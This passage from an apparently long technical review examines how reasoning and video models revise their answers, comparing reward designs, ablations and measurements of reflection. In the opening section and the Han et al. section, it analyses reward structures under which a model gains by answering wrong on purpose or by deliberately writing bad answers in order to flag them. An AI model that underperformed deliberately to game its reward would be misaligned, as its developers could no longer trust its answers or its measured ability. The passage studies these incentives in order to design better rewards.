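Rewarding improvement, meaning the final score minus the initial score, is worse. A wrong first answer earns r on average, because the model sometimes fixes it, while a right one earns −d on average, because the model can only keep it or break it. Being right at first therefore changes the expected reward by −(r + d), or −0.3 in the example. A model trained on this reward alone would maximize it by getting every first answer wrong.

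Some methods reward a correct final answer and add a bonus c for each fix. A correct first answer is then worth 1 − d − (1 + c)r. With the same rates, a bonus of 1 lowers this value from 0.7 to 0.5, and any bonus above 3.5 makes it negative. SCoRe's bonus is above 3.5, but it applies only to the second attempt.

Lin and colleagues tested this by training one model with a reward for the final answer plus a bonus for fixes, credited to everything the model wrote. They call this outcome training. They compared it with CoFIRE, starting both from the same supervised model and using the same questions:

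| Benchmark (initial → final accuracy) | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome training | CoFIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 60.4% → 60.1% | 60.3% → 60.8% | 64.2% → 64.5% |
| MLVU | 65.9% → 65.5% | 65.9% → 67.8% | 69.9% → 71.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3% → 57.6% | 57.9% → 61.2% | 62.3% → 65.2% |

On VideoMME, outcome training raised the reflection gain from −0.3 to +0.5 points while initial accuracy stayed near 60%. The other two benchmarks show the same pattern. Choosing between the two trained models by reflection gain would favor the outcome-trained one on all three benchmarks, even though CoFIRE's final answers are about 3.5 to 4 points more accurate.

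The paper calls the problem "confidence erosion", where "confidence" means the accuracy of the initial answer, not how sure the model is. "Erosion" is a strong word for a fall of at most 0.4 points. The formula predicts something closer to a stall, because a reward for the final answer still favors right initial answers, though more weakly, as long as 1 − r − d is positive.

When a model's first answer stops improving, it matters most if someone uses that answer. VideoAuto-R1, for example, often stops after the first answer and returns it. If users see only the final answer, the harm is indirect, because revision starts from more mistakes and can't fix them all.

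### How CoFIRE protects the first answer

CoFIRE's model sees a low-resolution preview of the whole video and up to eight sharper frames, then gives an initial answer. Next, it chooses to keep that answer, look at the same frames again, or search for new ones in one or more rounds. Training adds four protections.

Separate scores are the simplest. The initial answer earns credit only for being right. The revision earns +1 for a fix, −1.5 for a break, −0.2 for changing one wrong answer to another, and 0 for leaving the answer alone. The program subtracts the group's average from each score, without dividing by the standard deviation. For a group of four attempts, one of each kind, this gives:

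| Initial → final answer | Advantage for the initial answer | Advantage for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | +0.5 | +0.18 |
| Right → wrong | +0.5 | −1.33 |
| Wrong → right | −0.5 | +1.18 |
| Wrong → another wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.03 |

In the third row, training makes the mistake less likely and the repair more likely, which a single score for the whole response can't do. The −1.5 is based on the model's behavior before reinforcement learning. Its revisions at that stage would have averaged a score of zero with a penalty of about 1.43, so with a penalty of 1.5, revising the same way averages slightly below zero.

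The accuracy floor limits how far the model's initial accuracy may fall. Lin and colleagues recorded how the original Qwen model answered each training question and set the floor 10 points below its accuracy. The initial answer's credit is weighted by 1 + λ, where λ starts at zero. After each batch, λ changes by a tenth of the gap between the floor and the model's recent initial accuracy, rising when accuracy is below the floor and falling back toward zero when it is above. At 5 points below the floor, λ rises by 0.005 per batch, so doubling the weight would take 200 batches.

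The original model got 57.9% of the training questions right, which puts the floor at about 48%. The full version of CoFIRE also doubles the sampling rate for questions the original model got wrong, which lowers the floor to roughly 31%. A floor that low may rarely have had any effect.

CoFIRE uses anchoring to protect individual correct answers. If the original model answered a training question correctly, CoFIRE directly trains the new model to give the same option letter as its initial answer. It doesn't anchor the model to wrong answers. A further penalty keeps the probabilities of the initial option letters close to those of the supervised starting model. The penalty on later stages is ten times weaker, so they can change more.

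The last protection corrects the training update itself. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve some objective. Let p be the direction that improves the initial answer and q the direction that improves revision. When the two conflict, meaning that their dot product p · q is negative, CoFIRE replaces q with:

q′ = q − (p · q / p · p) p

For example, if p = (1, 0) and q = (−0.5, 1), adding them gives (0.5, 1), so revision cancels half the progress on the initial answer. The formula changes q to (0, 1), keeping the part that doesn't interfere with p, and the sum becomes (1, 1). To save computation, CoFIRE estimates the size of the correction from a small set of parameters in the model's top layers, so a real update can still contain some conflict.

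### Which protections mattered?

Lin and colleagues added the protections to outcome training one at a time and tested each version on VideoMME:

| Version | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Final accuracy, long videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | 60.3% | 60.8% | 51.8% |
| + separate credit for the initial answer | 61.0% | 61.6% | 52.7% |
| + anchoring of right answers | 62.3% | 62.4% | 54.0% |
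| + accuracy floor | 62.4% | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| + penalty on changes to the initial option letters | 62.3% | 62.3% | 54.1% |
| + scores for fixes and breaks | 62.0% | 62.3% | 53.8% |
| + gradient correction | 63.2% | 63.4% | 55.8% |
| + penalty on later stages, extra hard questions | 64.2% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Full version without gradient correction | 63.5% | 64.0% | 55.8% |

Separate credit directly tests the 1 − r − d argument, and it accounted for 0.7 points of the 3.9-point gain in initial accuracy. The discount on right first answers may be real, but it seems to explain only a small part of the stall. Anchoring and gradient correction each added more than a point. The floor added almost nothing, as expected if it was too low to matter. The last addition contributed one point, but it combines two changes, one of which is more practice on difficult questions.

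They ran each version only once. A step of 0.7 points is about 19 of VideoMME's 2,700 questions, and a second training run could easily differ by that much. The total improvement is more convincing, since it is about 100 questions and appears on all three benchmarks. But they didn't train a version to give a single answer without revising. Anchoring is extra supervised training on right answers, which might have helped such a version just as much.

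CoFIRE's advantage comes from better first answers rather than better repair. On questions where the model searched for new frames once, CoFIRE's first answers were right 49.8% of the time, against 37.2% for the outcome-trained model. The two models fixed nearly the same share of their wrong first answers, 26.3% for CoFIRE and 26.6% for the outcome-trained model.

Revision itself contributed very little on VideoMME. The paper reports that, among the 424 questions with one search, revision corrected 56 wrong answers and made 47 correct answers wrong. McNemar's test statistic for these counts is only 0.62, so the net gain of nine answers could easily be chance. In one of the 47 cases, the model first answered correctly that a traveler had covered 3,224 miles. It then searched for the total distance, found a graphic reading "254,000 miles" and switched to that option, but the graphic showed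 the length of the American rail network in 1916.

Heavier penalties for breaks didn't help. Raising the penalty from 1.5 to 2 cut the number of searches by a third and lowered final accuracy. The model had become less likely to revise but no better at answering.

### Rewarding the revision or the quality of the reflection

CoFIRE scores the initial answer and the revision separately. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han and colleagues put more of the protection into the order of training and the size of each reward. Their models write an answer, a critique that ends in a verdict, and a revision if the verdict is "incorrect". In the first stage, only the initial answer and the critique receive training. In the second stage, the whole response does, and its reward is the sum of the final answer's score, a score for the revision and a format reward. Leaving out the format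 reward, the totals are:

| Outcome | Second-stage reward |
|---|---|
| Right, not revised | 1.0 |
| Wrong → right | 0.9 |
| Right → right, after an unnecessary revision | 0.5 |
| Wrong, not revised | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong, after a revision | −0.3 |
| Right → wrong | −0.5 |

A model gets a slightly higher reward for answering correctly at once than for fixing a mistake. Revising a wrong answer has a positive expected reward only if the chance of success is above 25%. If that chance is 20%, the average reward is −0.06, about 1.06 less than for a right first answer left unchanged. With a reward for the final answer only, the difference would be 0.8. These scores therefore remove the discount that Lin and colleagues describe.

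This may not have been intended. The revision score for a fix is −0.1, but the paper introduces the revision scores as a way to encourage successful revisions. If the minus sign is a mistake, a fix earns 1.1, more than being right from the start.

Training in stages gave better final answers than training everything at once, in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But the comparison model was rewarded only for its final answer, so the gain could come from the staging, the reward or both. A test by Han and colleagues of the first stage, which normally gave equal weight to right initial answers and right verdicts, is more revealing. Halving the weight on initial answers cut their 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five math benchmarks from 25.95% to 13.12%, while halving the weight on verdicts instead raised it to 27.73%.

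One possible reason is that a model can earn the verdict reward by writing a bad answer and correctly calling it bad. Before this training, the model's verdicts were right about 66% of the time. At that rate, an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate failure only if it has at least a 34% chance of being right. Halving the weight on initial answers raises that minimum to 69%.

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) reward a model for the text of its reflections. A strong language model reads the whole response and scores its reflections from 0 to 10. It checks whether they judge earlier steps correctly, propose a valid correction, locate the error precisely, verify in depth and open up new lines of reasoning. A reflection that misjudges whether an earlier step is correct can score at most 2.

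In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this reward worked only when combined with a reward for the right answer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME stayed at around 42% to 44% with either reward alone, but peaked at nearly 49% with both. The scoring guide might still encourage the habit that CoFIRE tries to prevent, because it gives 6 to 8 points for finding and fixing an error. A solution with no errors can't earn points that way, but it can score 9 or 10 if the model confirms the answer by a different method. The guide could therefore make first answers either better or worse.

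The paper's test of revision can't settle this, because the trained model revised another model's answers. Accuracy on the 30 AIME problems rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, as the trained model corrected nine wrong answers and changed one correct answer to a wrong one. But it scored 63.1% when it solved the problems itself, so it could have made many of those corrections by ignoring the faulty solution and starting over.

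### Do the video results apply to larger text models?

The 1 − r − d formula applies to any model rewarded for its final answer, but the discount depends on how often revision changes the result. Video systems can find evidence that the first answer lacked. CoFIRE's model fixed 26.3% of its mistakes after one search for new frames, but only 6.2% when it looked at the same frames again. A text model that rereads its own work is closer to a video model looking at the same frames. At SCoRe's fix and break rates, a right first answer would still be worth 0.83. Text models that can search the web or run code may have higher fix rates, and so a larger discount.

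Some experiments with text models do show a loss of accuracy. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained over several turns became less accurate when they had only one. The loss was smaller when success in a later turn earned less reward, which fits the idea that models learn to rely on further tries. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B did worse when it learned reasoning and self-correction together than when it learned them one after the other. The difference was about 2 points on MATH and between 0.2 and 3.8 points on GSM8K.

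Other experiments found the opposite. In *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026), training built on refinement raised Qwen3-4B's first-attempt accuracy by 5.77 points. In the chart-to-code experiments, Tang and colleagues at one stage trained only the second attempt, and the first attempt improved too. They later trained both attempts together and got the best results by rewarding only the final one, despite the warning against this kind of reward in CoFIRE's analysis. Evidently, because the attempts share parameters, training one can improve the other as well as interfere with it.

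*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) comes closest to testing how to protect the first answer in text models. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges that argument and then answers again. It earns 1 point for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right judgement and 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if both the first answer and the counterargument's answer were wrong. A model that gets every step right therefore earns 2.4, the same as one that judges the argument correctly and recovers from two wrong answers. Because recovering is harder and earns no more, the model has little reason to start with a mistake.

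They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B this way and compared them with the same models trained only to give a correct first answer. They measured separately how much improvement came from better first answers and how much from better decisions when challenged. Better first answers added 1.26 points for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma, compared with 1.01 and 1.42 for the models trained only on first answers. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so there is no clear sign that learning to revise harmed the first answer. Better decisions when challenged added another 11 points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma.

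All these models are small. Abbasloo and Cheng's largest has 14 billion parameters, and most of the others have 9 billion or fewer. A larger model might have more capacity to learn both skills without interference, but none of these experiments tests that. A developer can check for the problem by tracking the accuracy of first answers throughout training and comparing it with that of a model trained on the same questions to answer only once.

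## Do reasoning models change their answers when they reconsider?

Reasoning models usually don't change their answers when they reconsider. Even without being told to revise, a reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its reasoning, writes "Wait" and keeps going. In the open models researchers have examined, most of this later text repeats that answer. Only a small share changes it, but on some questions the change determines whether the final answer is correct.

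### Finding the answers inside the reasoning

Kang and colleagues use a second language model to extract candidate answers from the reasoning. This extractor also counts a line that is one trivial step from an answer. For example, if the question asks for the last three digits of N and a line gives N = 123456, the extractor records 456. The extractor doesn't need to solve the problem, because a separate program compares each candidate with the known answer.

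Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection, and label it by what happens to the answer:

| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirming |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirming |
| Wrong | Right | Correcting |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Suppose a model works on the pen question and writes "60 cents. Wait, the total would be 3.20. So 30 cents. Check: 0.30 + 2.30 = 2.60. Yes, 30 cents." This contains three candidates, with a correcting reflection between the first two and a confirming one between the last two. The extractor is instructed to record every restatement, so if the model then adds "The answer is 30 cents", that counts as another confirming reflection even though the model did no further checking.

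### How often does the answer change?

Kang and colleagues applied this to eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the AMC (an easier contest), Olympiad Bench and MATH500, for a total of 3,427 responses per model. More than 90% of the reflections were confirming, and in most cases fewer than 2% were correcting. These are the averages over the five datasets:

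| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first candidate | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
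| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

All eight models improved when they continued reasoning, but by no more than 3.5 points. Magistral-Small used about 40% of its reasoning tokens to gain 3 points.

The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because it is a share of all reflections rather than of wrong answers. If 100 responses have five candidates each, they contain 400 reflections. If 20 of the first candidates are wrong and the model corrects four of them, only 1% of the reflections are corrections, but the model has fixed 20% of its initial mistakes. The accuracies in the table give a minimum for the share of initial mistakes each model fixed. Qwen3-8B's first candidate was wrong 18.8% of the time and its net gain was 3.5 points, so it must have fixed at least 19% of those errors. For the other models, the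 minimum is between 7% and 17%.

On MATH500, Qwen3-8B went from 92.2% to 97.4%, so it fixed at least two thirds of its wrong first candidates. Some of those candidates may not have been real answers, though. If the extractor picks out an intermediate result instead of an answer, the model will seem to correct itself when it reaches the real one. On AIME 2024, where problems are much harder, the same model gained only 0.4 points.

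The models also restated or rechecked their answers more often on easier problems. Magistral-Small produced an average of 9.3 candidate answers per response on MATH500 but 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less correction in the original DeepSeek-R1, where checking after an initial answer corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

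### Does training on reflections teach a model to correct itself?

It's odd that training on long reasoning helps so much if later reasoning rarely changes the answer. Kang and colleagues tested this by cutting off reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They used only responses that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. The original model then wrote a final answer from each shortened text, and fewer than 0.5% of these answers differed from the candidate at the cut.

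They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the results, keeping each training set at 28 million tokens. The set with one candidate per example therefore had 6,754 problems, while the set with six had 3,405. When the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the six-candidate set were still 4.05 points more accurate on average. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for 0.3. When it came from DeepSeek-R1, better first candidates accounted for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15.

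Kang and colleagues suggest that the later text shows the model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it choose a good one at the start. They didn't test this directly, but they did test whether examples of successful correction matter by varying the share of training examples that contained one from 0% to 100%. Accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen, with no trend. The chance that a wrong candidate would be followed by a right one also stayed around 4% to 6%.

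Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. After training, the accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller of the two models tested and by 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflections rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* that models keep checking because of the way GRPO assigns credit. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and marked the first sentence in each response at which a program could extract the correct answer. As training went on, checking words became more common both before and after that point. Among responses to the same question, successful ones also repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful ones. GRPO gives every token in a successful response the same advantage, so it can reward the repetition along with the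 reasoning that found the answer.

Their remedy is to cut a successful response soon after the correct answer appears, have the model finish it from there, and score the shorter version higher. This shortened the reasoning while preserving accuracy. Reasoning past the first correct answer can still be useful, though, because the model can't check its answer against the correct one as the training program can, and the same habit of checking might catch an error on another question.

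### What does stopping early cost?

Kang and colleagues also tested stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first candidate answer, using a small model they trained to detect candidates as Qwen3-8B wrote them. In a second version, another small model first predicted from the question whether reflection was likely to correct a mistake. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate.

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
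|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 84.7% | 15,125 |
| First candidate | 80.9% | 10,601 |
| First or third, depending on the question | 81.8% | 11,414 |

The second version saved 24.5% of the tokens and lost 2.9 points. The loss is modest for a user who cares mainly about cost, but it means almost a fifth more wrong answers. On MATH500, stopping at the first candidate saved nearly half the tokens and more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. A more cautious setting saved 12% of the tokens and lost one point.

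### When can reconsidering make a large difference?

An average gain of 3 points can include very large changes on a few questions. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a theory of when such changes should happen. It treats a solution as a chain of n steps. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.8, a 20-step solution succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and a 40-step solution about once in 7,500.

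In their theory, the model reflects on each failed attempt and marks one step as wrong. All the attempts and marks stay in the context. Every mark lowers the chance of taking that step again:

new score of a step = original score − η × number of times marked

The score is a logit, which the model converts into a probability, so each mark multiplies the step's relative likelihood by e^(−η). With η = 0.5, four marks reduce that likelihood to about 14% of its original value.

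The benefit depends on which step the model marks as wrong. Take the faulty pen solution "2.60 − 2 = 0.60, so the pen costs 60 cents." A model that rejects only the conclusion may keep the subtraction and build another wrong answer on it, whereas rejecting the subtraction also rules out everything that could follow from it. The theory's central condition is therefore that reflection must find the *earliest* error reasonably often, though it can take several occurrences of the same mistake to become reliable.

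Under this condition, the number of attempts needed is at most about:

nWm + (nW / qη) × log(1/γ) + (1/q²) × log(1/δ)

Here W is the largest number of options at any step, m is how often a mistake must recur before the model can recognize it, q is the chance of then finding the earliest error, γ is the lowest chance that the model gives to a right next step, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. Because n is a multiplier rather than an exponent, doubling the length of the solution roughly doubles the limit.

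The advantage disappears if reflection finds only late errors. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model marks only steps in the second half of an n-step solution until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, its chance of getting the first step right stays the same for 2^(n/2) attempts. For a 20-step solution, that is 1,024 attempts. Endorsing a wrong step also makes the model more likely to take it again. By this account, a reflection that repeats a wrong answer without finding any fault doesn't help and may do harm.

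Their experiments support parts of the theory. When Qwen3-4B had to find a single planted error in a chain of arithmetic, it sometimes named the right step and sometimes a later one. In another test, on AIME 2025, a model answered, resumed its reasoning after an inserted "Wait", and answered again, for several rounds. After each round the researchers sampled 20 completions to estimate how often the model would be right. The number of correct samples rose from zero to nearly all 20 within a few rounds on some questions, but fell or stayed the same on others.

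A model with a 14% chance of answering a question correctly would still fail all 20 samples about 5% of the time, so a score of zero doesn't mean the question was hopeless. Even from 14%, a rise to nearly 100% is a large change. The model may have kept solving the problem rather than found a mistake, since each reflection could run to 1,000 tokens in one version of the test. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't report how many questions improved and how many got worse, so the test shows that large changes happen but not how common they are.

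The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already rejected, but real models often do. When models always chose the most probable token, such loops appeared in 83% of failed AIME 2025 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 52% from a 7-billion one and 44% from a 14-billion one. With some randomness in the choice, the shares fell to 48%, 38% and 28%.

### Can a model recover from a bad start?

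Finding an error in a text is different from abandoning it while writing. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested both abilities with the same material. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful reasoning:

- Uninformative: filler such as "Let me break this down step by step", with no content.
- Irrelevant: reasoning about an entirely different question.
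- Misdirecting: reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) for a different polynomial when the task asks for p(8).
- Incorrect: an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

They first showed each text to models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and asked whether it was helpful. Most models recognized the first three kinds, and larger ones did better. All did poorly on incorrect reasoning. The models were much better at solving the questions themselves than at judging whether someone else's solution was right.

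Then the researchers inserted the text at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of text, by up to 92% of its original value. The models could nearly always identify irrelevant reasoning when asked, but they often continued it when it appeared as their own. When the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern.

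The team read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short insertions. In 28, the model had continued with the wrong question. In 29, it had reconsidered at least once, but it checked the details of its work and never detected that it was answering a different question.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was incorrect reasoning or a complete misdirecting solution, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. In those first two cases, accuracy still reached at most about half of what the models achieved with no insertion. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes changed almost nothing.

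These results probably overstate how badly models handle their own mistakes, because a model would rarely begin by answering an unrelated question, and a much weaker model wrote the incorrect solutions. But the results do show that a model can spot a fault when asked and still fail to act on it while reasoning.

### Why counting "wait" doesn't measure revision

Many papers estimate how much a model reflects by counting words such as "wait". But a model can write "Wait, let me check. 0.30 + 2.30 = 2.60. Yes, 30 cents" without changing its answer. It can also change its answer without using any of the usual words, as in "60 cents. No, that makes 3.20. 30 cents". In the failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model reconsidered but kept solving the wrong problem.

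How often a model writes words like "rethink" may have little to do with its accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one math problem. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. They also counted the test responses that contained "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". The count rose when the model trained on one problem, especially after about 1,250 training steps, but fell slightly when it trained on 1,209.

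The researchers interpret the rise in reflection words as a sign of more complex reasoning. However, it came when the model's responses to the training problem were growing much longer, shortly before they turned into a mixture of correct steps and multilingual gibberish. Test responses stayed readable, but the rise may have been a side effect of training on one problem for too long.

Prompt wording affects the count too. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that adding "Be concise" to a prompt made two small reasoning models less likely to write "Wait", while "Be detailed" had the opposite effect. Two templates could therefore differ in measured "reflection" just because one asks for more detail.

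*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) still counts any response with an expression such as "wait", "let me check" or "verify" as reflective. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a language model read the response, and doesn't count a statement of confidence or doubt unless the response also checks, reconsiders or corrects something. This measures checking better, but one still has to compare the candidate answers to find out whether the answer changed.

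### What happens when software blocks the confirmations?

If most reflections only confirm earlier work, removing them should save tokens and do little harm. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found a simple way to remove some of them. When a reflection went on to affirm earlier work, the model had usually given its first word a lower probability than in other reflections. Their method, which needs no training, therefore blocks "wait" whenever its probability is below a threshold, so the model has to choose another word.

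These are the settings that they highlight, with accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, AMC 2023, GSM8K and MATH500:

| Model | Threshold | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.9 | 64.9% | 64.2% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.7 | 81.3% | 82.0% | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.7 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 11.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.7 | 92.2% | 92.1% | 9.1% |
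| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 8.4% |

Average accuracy barely changed, which fits the finding that most reflections confirm the answer the model already has. But on the hard problems of AIME 2024, all five models lost accuracy at a threshold of 0.9, by between 1.6 and 4.1 points. The best threshold also differed between models, and it was chosen from the same results that the paper reports. Blocking one word stops some useful reflections, while a model can still start a useless one with "But" or "Let me double-check".

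*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a model's internal activity instead. It compared the model's internal state just before "wait" with its state at similar points where no "wait" followed, then used the average difference to turn reflection up or down. Turning it down cut output length by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy, while turning it up raised accuracy by up to 12% on some benchmarks. More reflection can therefore help, although the adjustment may also affect other things, such as how thoroughly the model works through each step.

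### Do the findings hold in newer work?

Most studies from 2026 find that the first answer is hard to improve on. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors", 2026) concludes that a reasoning model's first solution is its best.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a rarer event, in which a model drops its whole approach and tries a different one. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on math, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o examine more than a million responses. Only about 6.3% contained such a shift, and shifts didn't become more common with training. Responses with a shift were typically less accurate than those without one. This doesn't prove that the shifts did harm, because a model may be more likely to change its approach on questions it finds hard.

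Prompting the models to reconsider worked better. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They then gave it a message beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." When uncertainty was high, this improved accuracy on all three kinds of task, including by 8.41 points on MATH-500. Shifts that the models made on their own didn't reliably help, even when uncertainty was high. This is a reason to trigger a rethink selectively, as VideoAuto-R1 does with its confidence threshold, instead of relying on the model to start one at the right moment.

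The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models looped less in Wolf and colleagues' tests, but a short irrelevant opening distracted them more easily in Yang and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-R1-0528, by far the largest of the eight models in Kang and colleagues' study, gained the least from continuing, partly because it had the fewest mistakes left to fix. That model dates from 2025, and most of the models in the newer experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers can't easily run these tests on the leading commercial models. Yang and colleagues, for example, had to leave out OpenAI's o1 because users can't access its reasoning.

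## On which tasks does revising beat answering directly?

Revising beats answering directly mainly on questions that take several steps of calculation or deduction. When the hard part is seeing what is in an image or video, written reasoning usually adds little and sometimes lowers accuracy. In many experiments, the model reasoned before giving its "direct" answers too, which affects the measured gain.

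### Two answers to the same video questions

VideoAuto-R1 allows an unusually clean comparison because it answers each question twice, once before its reasoning and once after. Liu and colleagues scored both answers. The table also shows the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from:

| Benchmark | Original model | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 66.0% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
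| MVBench | 67.1% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| MMVU | 66.2% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| MVP | 36.5% | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| VideoMMMU | 54.7% | 54.6% | 58.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, training improved the first answer by 1.3 to 3.8 points, and reasoning added at most another 0.8. On VideoMMMU, whose questions often require calculation, the trained model's first answer was no better than the original model's, and reasoning added 4.1 points. Always giving the second answer took 91 tokens on average, compared with 8 for giving only the first.

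Reasoning helped most on VideoMMMU, where the model also gave its first answers a lower average probability (0.87) than on MVBench (0.95) or MMVU (0.93).

The VideoMMMU gain may be somewhat overstated, because a strict grader would mark the fallback sentence in the first box as wrong. If the model used the fallback on a fifth of the questions, each with ten options, random guesses would have raised its first score by 2 points and halved the gain. The model should use the fallback most often on questions that need calculation, so the effect should be largest there.

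A version built on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, shows a similar split between benchmarks. With the same confidence rule, it scored 65.0% on VideoMMMU, 4 points above its starting model, and 71.7% on VideoMME, 0.8 points below it.

### Do other video models gain from reasoning?

Liu and colleagues also tested three video models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. All three came from Qwen2.5-VL. Each model answered the same questions directly and with its usual reasoning prompt, from the same video input. This table shows how reasoning changed the scores, in points:

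| Model | VideoMME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA | Tokens, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −7.1 | 18 → 386 |
| Time-R1 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +2.2 | 9 → 138 |
| VideoChat-R1 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.2 | +3.4 | +1.4 | 4 → 126 |

Reasoning lowered all nine scores on the first three benchmarks and raised all three on VideoMMMU. Five of the nine losses are under half a point, and a loss of 0.3 on VideoMME is about eight questions. The nine results also aren't independent, because the models all derive from the original Qwen model and answered the same questions. Still, there is no sign that reasoning helped on the first three benchmarks. The original Qwen model, answering directly, scored higher on all three than any of the models derived from it did with reasoning.

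The questions that a model got right with reasoning and wrong without it were typically about math or physics, such as ones about a lecture with a derivation on a blackboard. The picture was clear, the question or options contained symbols, and the answer took several steps. On questions about recognizing an object or an action, the models tended to describe the video at length, go through the options and give the same answer they would have given without reasoning.

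To compare ways of training, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data in four ways:

| Training | Average tokens | VideoMME | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 54.7 | 52.9 |
| Supervised, answer only | 2.3 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 2.5 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 54.4 | 58.8 |
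| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 149 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| VideoAuto-R1 | 44 | 67.3 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 60.0 |

The two middle rows, both for reinforcement learning, differ only in whether the model reasons. Reasoning added 2.0 points on VideoMMMU and 0.1 on VideoMME. Liu and colleagues call the VideoMMMU gain substantial, but supervised training on answers alone did just as well on that benchmark, using about two tokens per response instead of 149. VideoAuto-R1 beat both by about 2 points.

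The version trained to decide for itself whether to think doesn't fit the pattern. Forcing it to reason on every question, rather than on none, raised its score from 65.3% to 68.0% on MMVU and from 36.5% to 39.3% on MVP, but lowered it from 55.4% to 54.8% on VideoMMMU. The type of question is therefore only part of the explanation. A model also has to learn to reason well about that type, and this version may have had too little practice.

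### When the difficulty lies in seeing

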